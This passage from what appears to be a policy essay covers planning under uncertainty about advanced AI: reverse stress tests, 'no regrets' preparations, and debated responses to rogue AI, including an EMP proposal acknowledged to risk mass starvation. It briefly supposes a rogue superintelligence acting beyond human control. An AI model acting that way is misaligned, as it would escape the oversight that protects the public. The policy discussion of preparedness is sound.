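A planner can run a reverse stress test on each plan, group the extreme scenarios that make it fail in the same way, and keep one from each group. The mildest is usually the best choice because more people will take it seriously. The planner can leave out any extreme scenario that makes no plan fail and suggests no new one.

The planner then has to test each precaution in the other worlds, including the opposite one. The manual fallback does well because, if payments never fail, the only losses are the ministry's 2 million and some clerks' idle time. Officials therefore need to compare only one probability with the break-even point.

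Many other preparations are similar. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure whoever the attacker was. In Ottawa, one participant compared preparing for rogue AI to building wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues more broadly for resilience because the value of AI depends on how much of its benefit remains after accidents and misuse. People can agree on such measures without agreeing about the future. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together members of Congress and security experts to discuss "no regrets" preparations, although they were uncertain when very advanced AI would arrive.

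The "no regrets" label still needs checking. Cass-Beggs and da Mota put widespread adoption of reliable AI on that list, but too much adoption is one of the dangers in Precarious Precipice. Some responses to rogue AI would be disastrous if the alarm were false. Participants in Ottawa discussed destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses and acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation.

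Some precautions would help in one extreme world but do harm in the opposite one. For these, the conventional approach that Cass-Beggs and da Mota reject seems better. Governments can prepare the measure, decide what evidence would justify using it, and wait. Waiting is a mistake if the evidence would come too late to act on, as it might with a rogue superintelligence. In that case officials have to judge which of the two worlds is more likely, and by how much.
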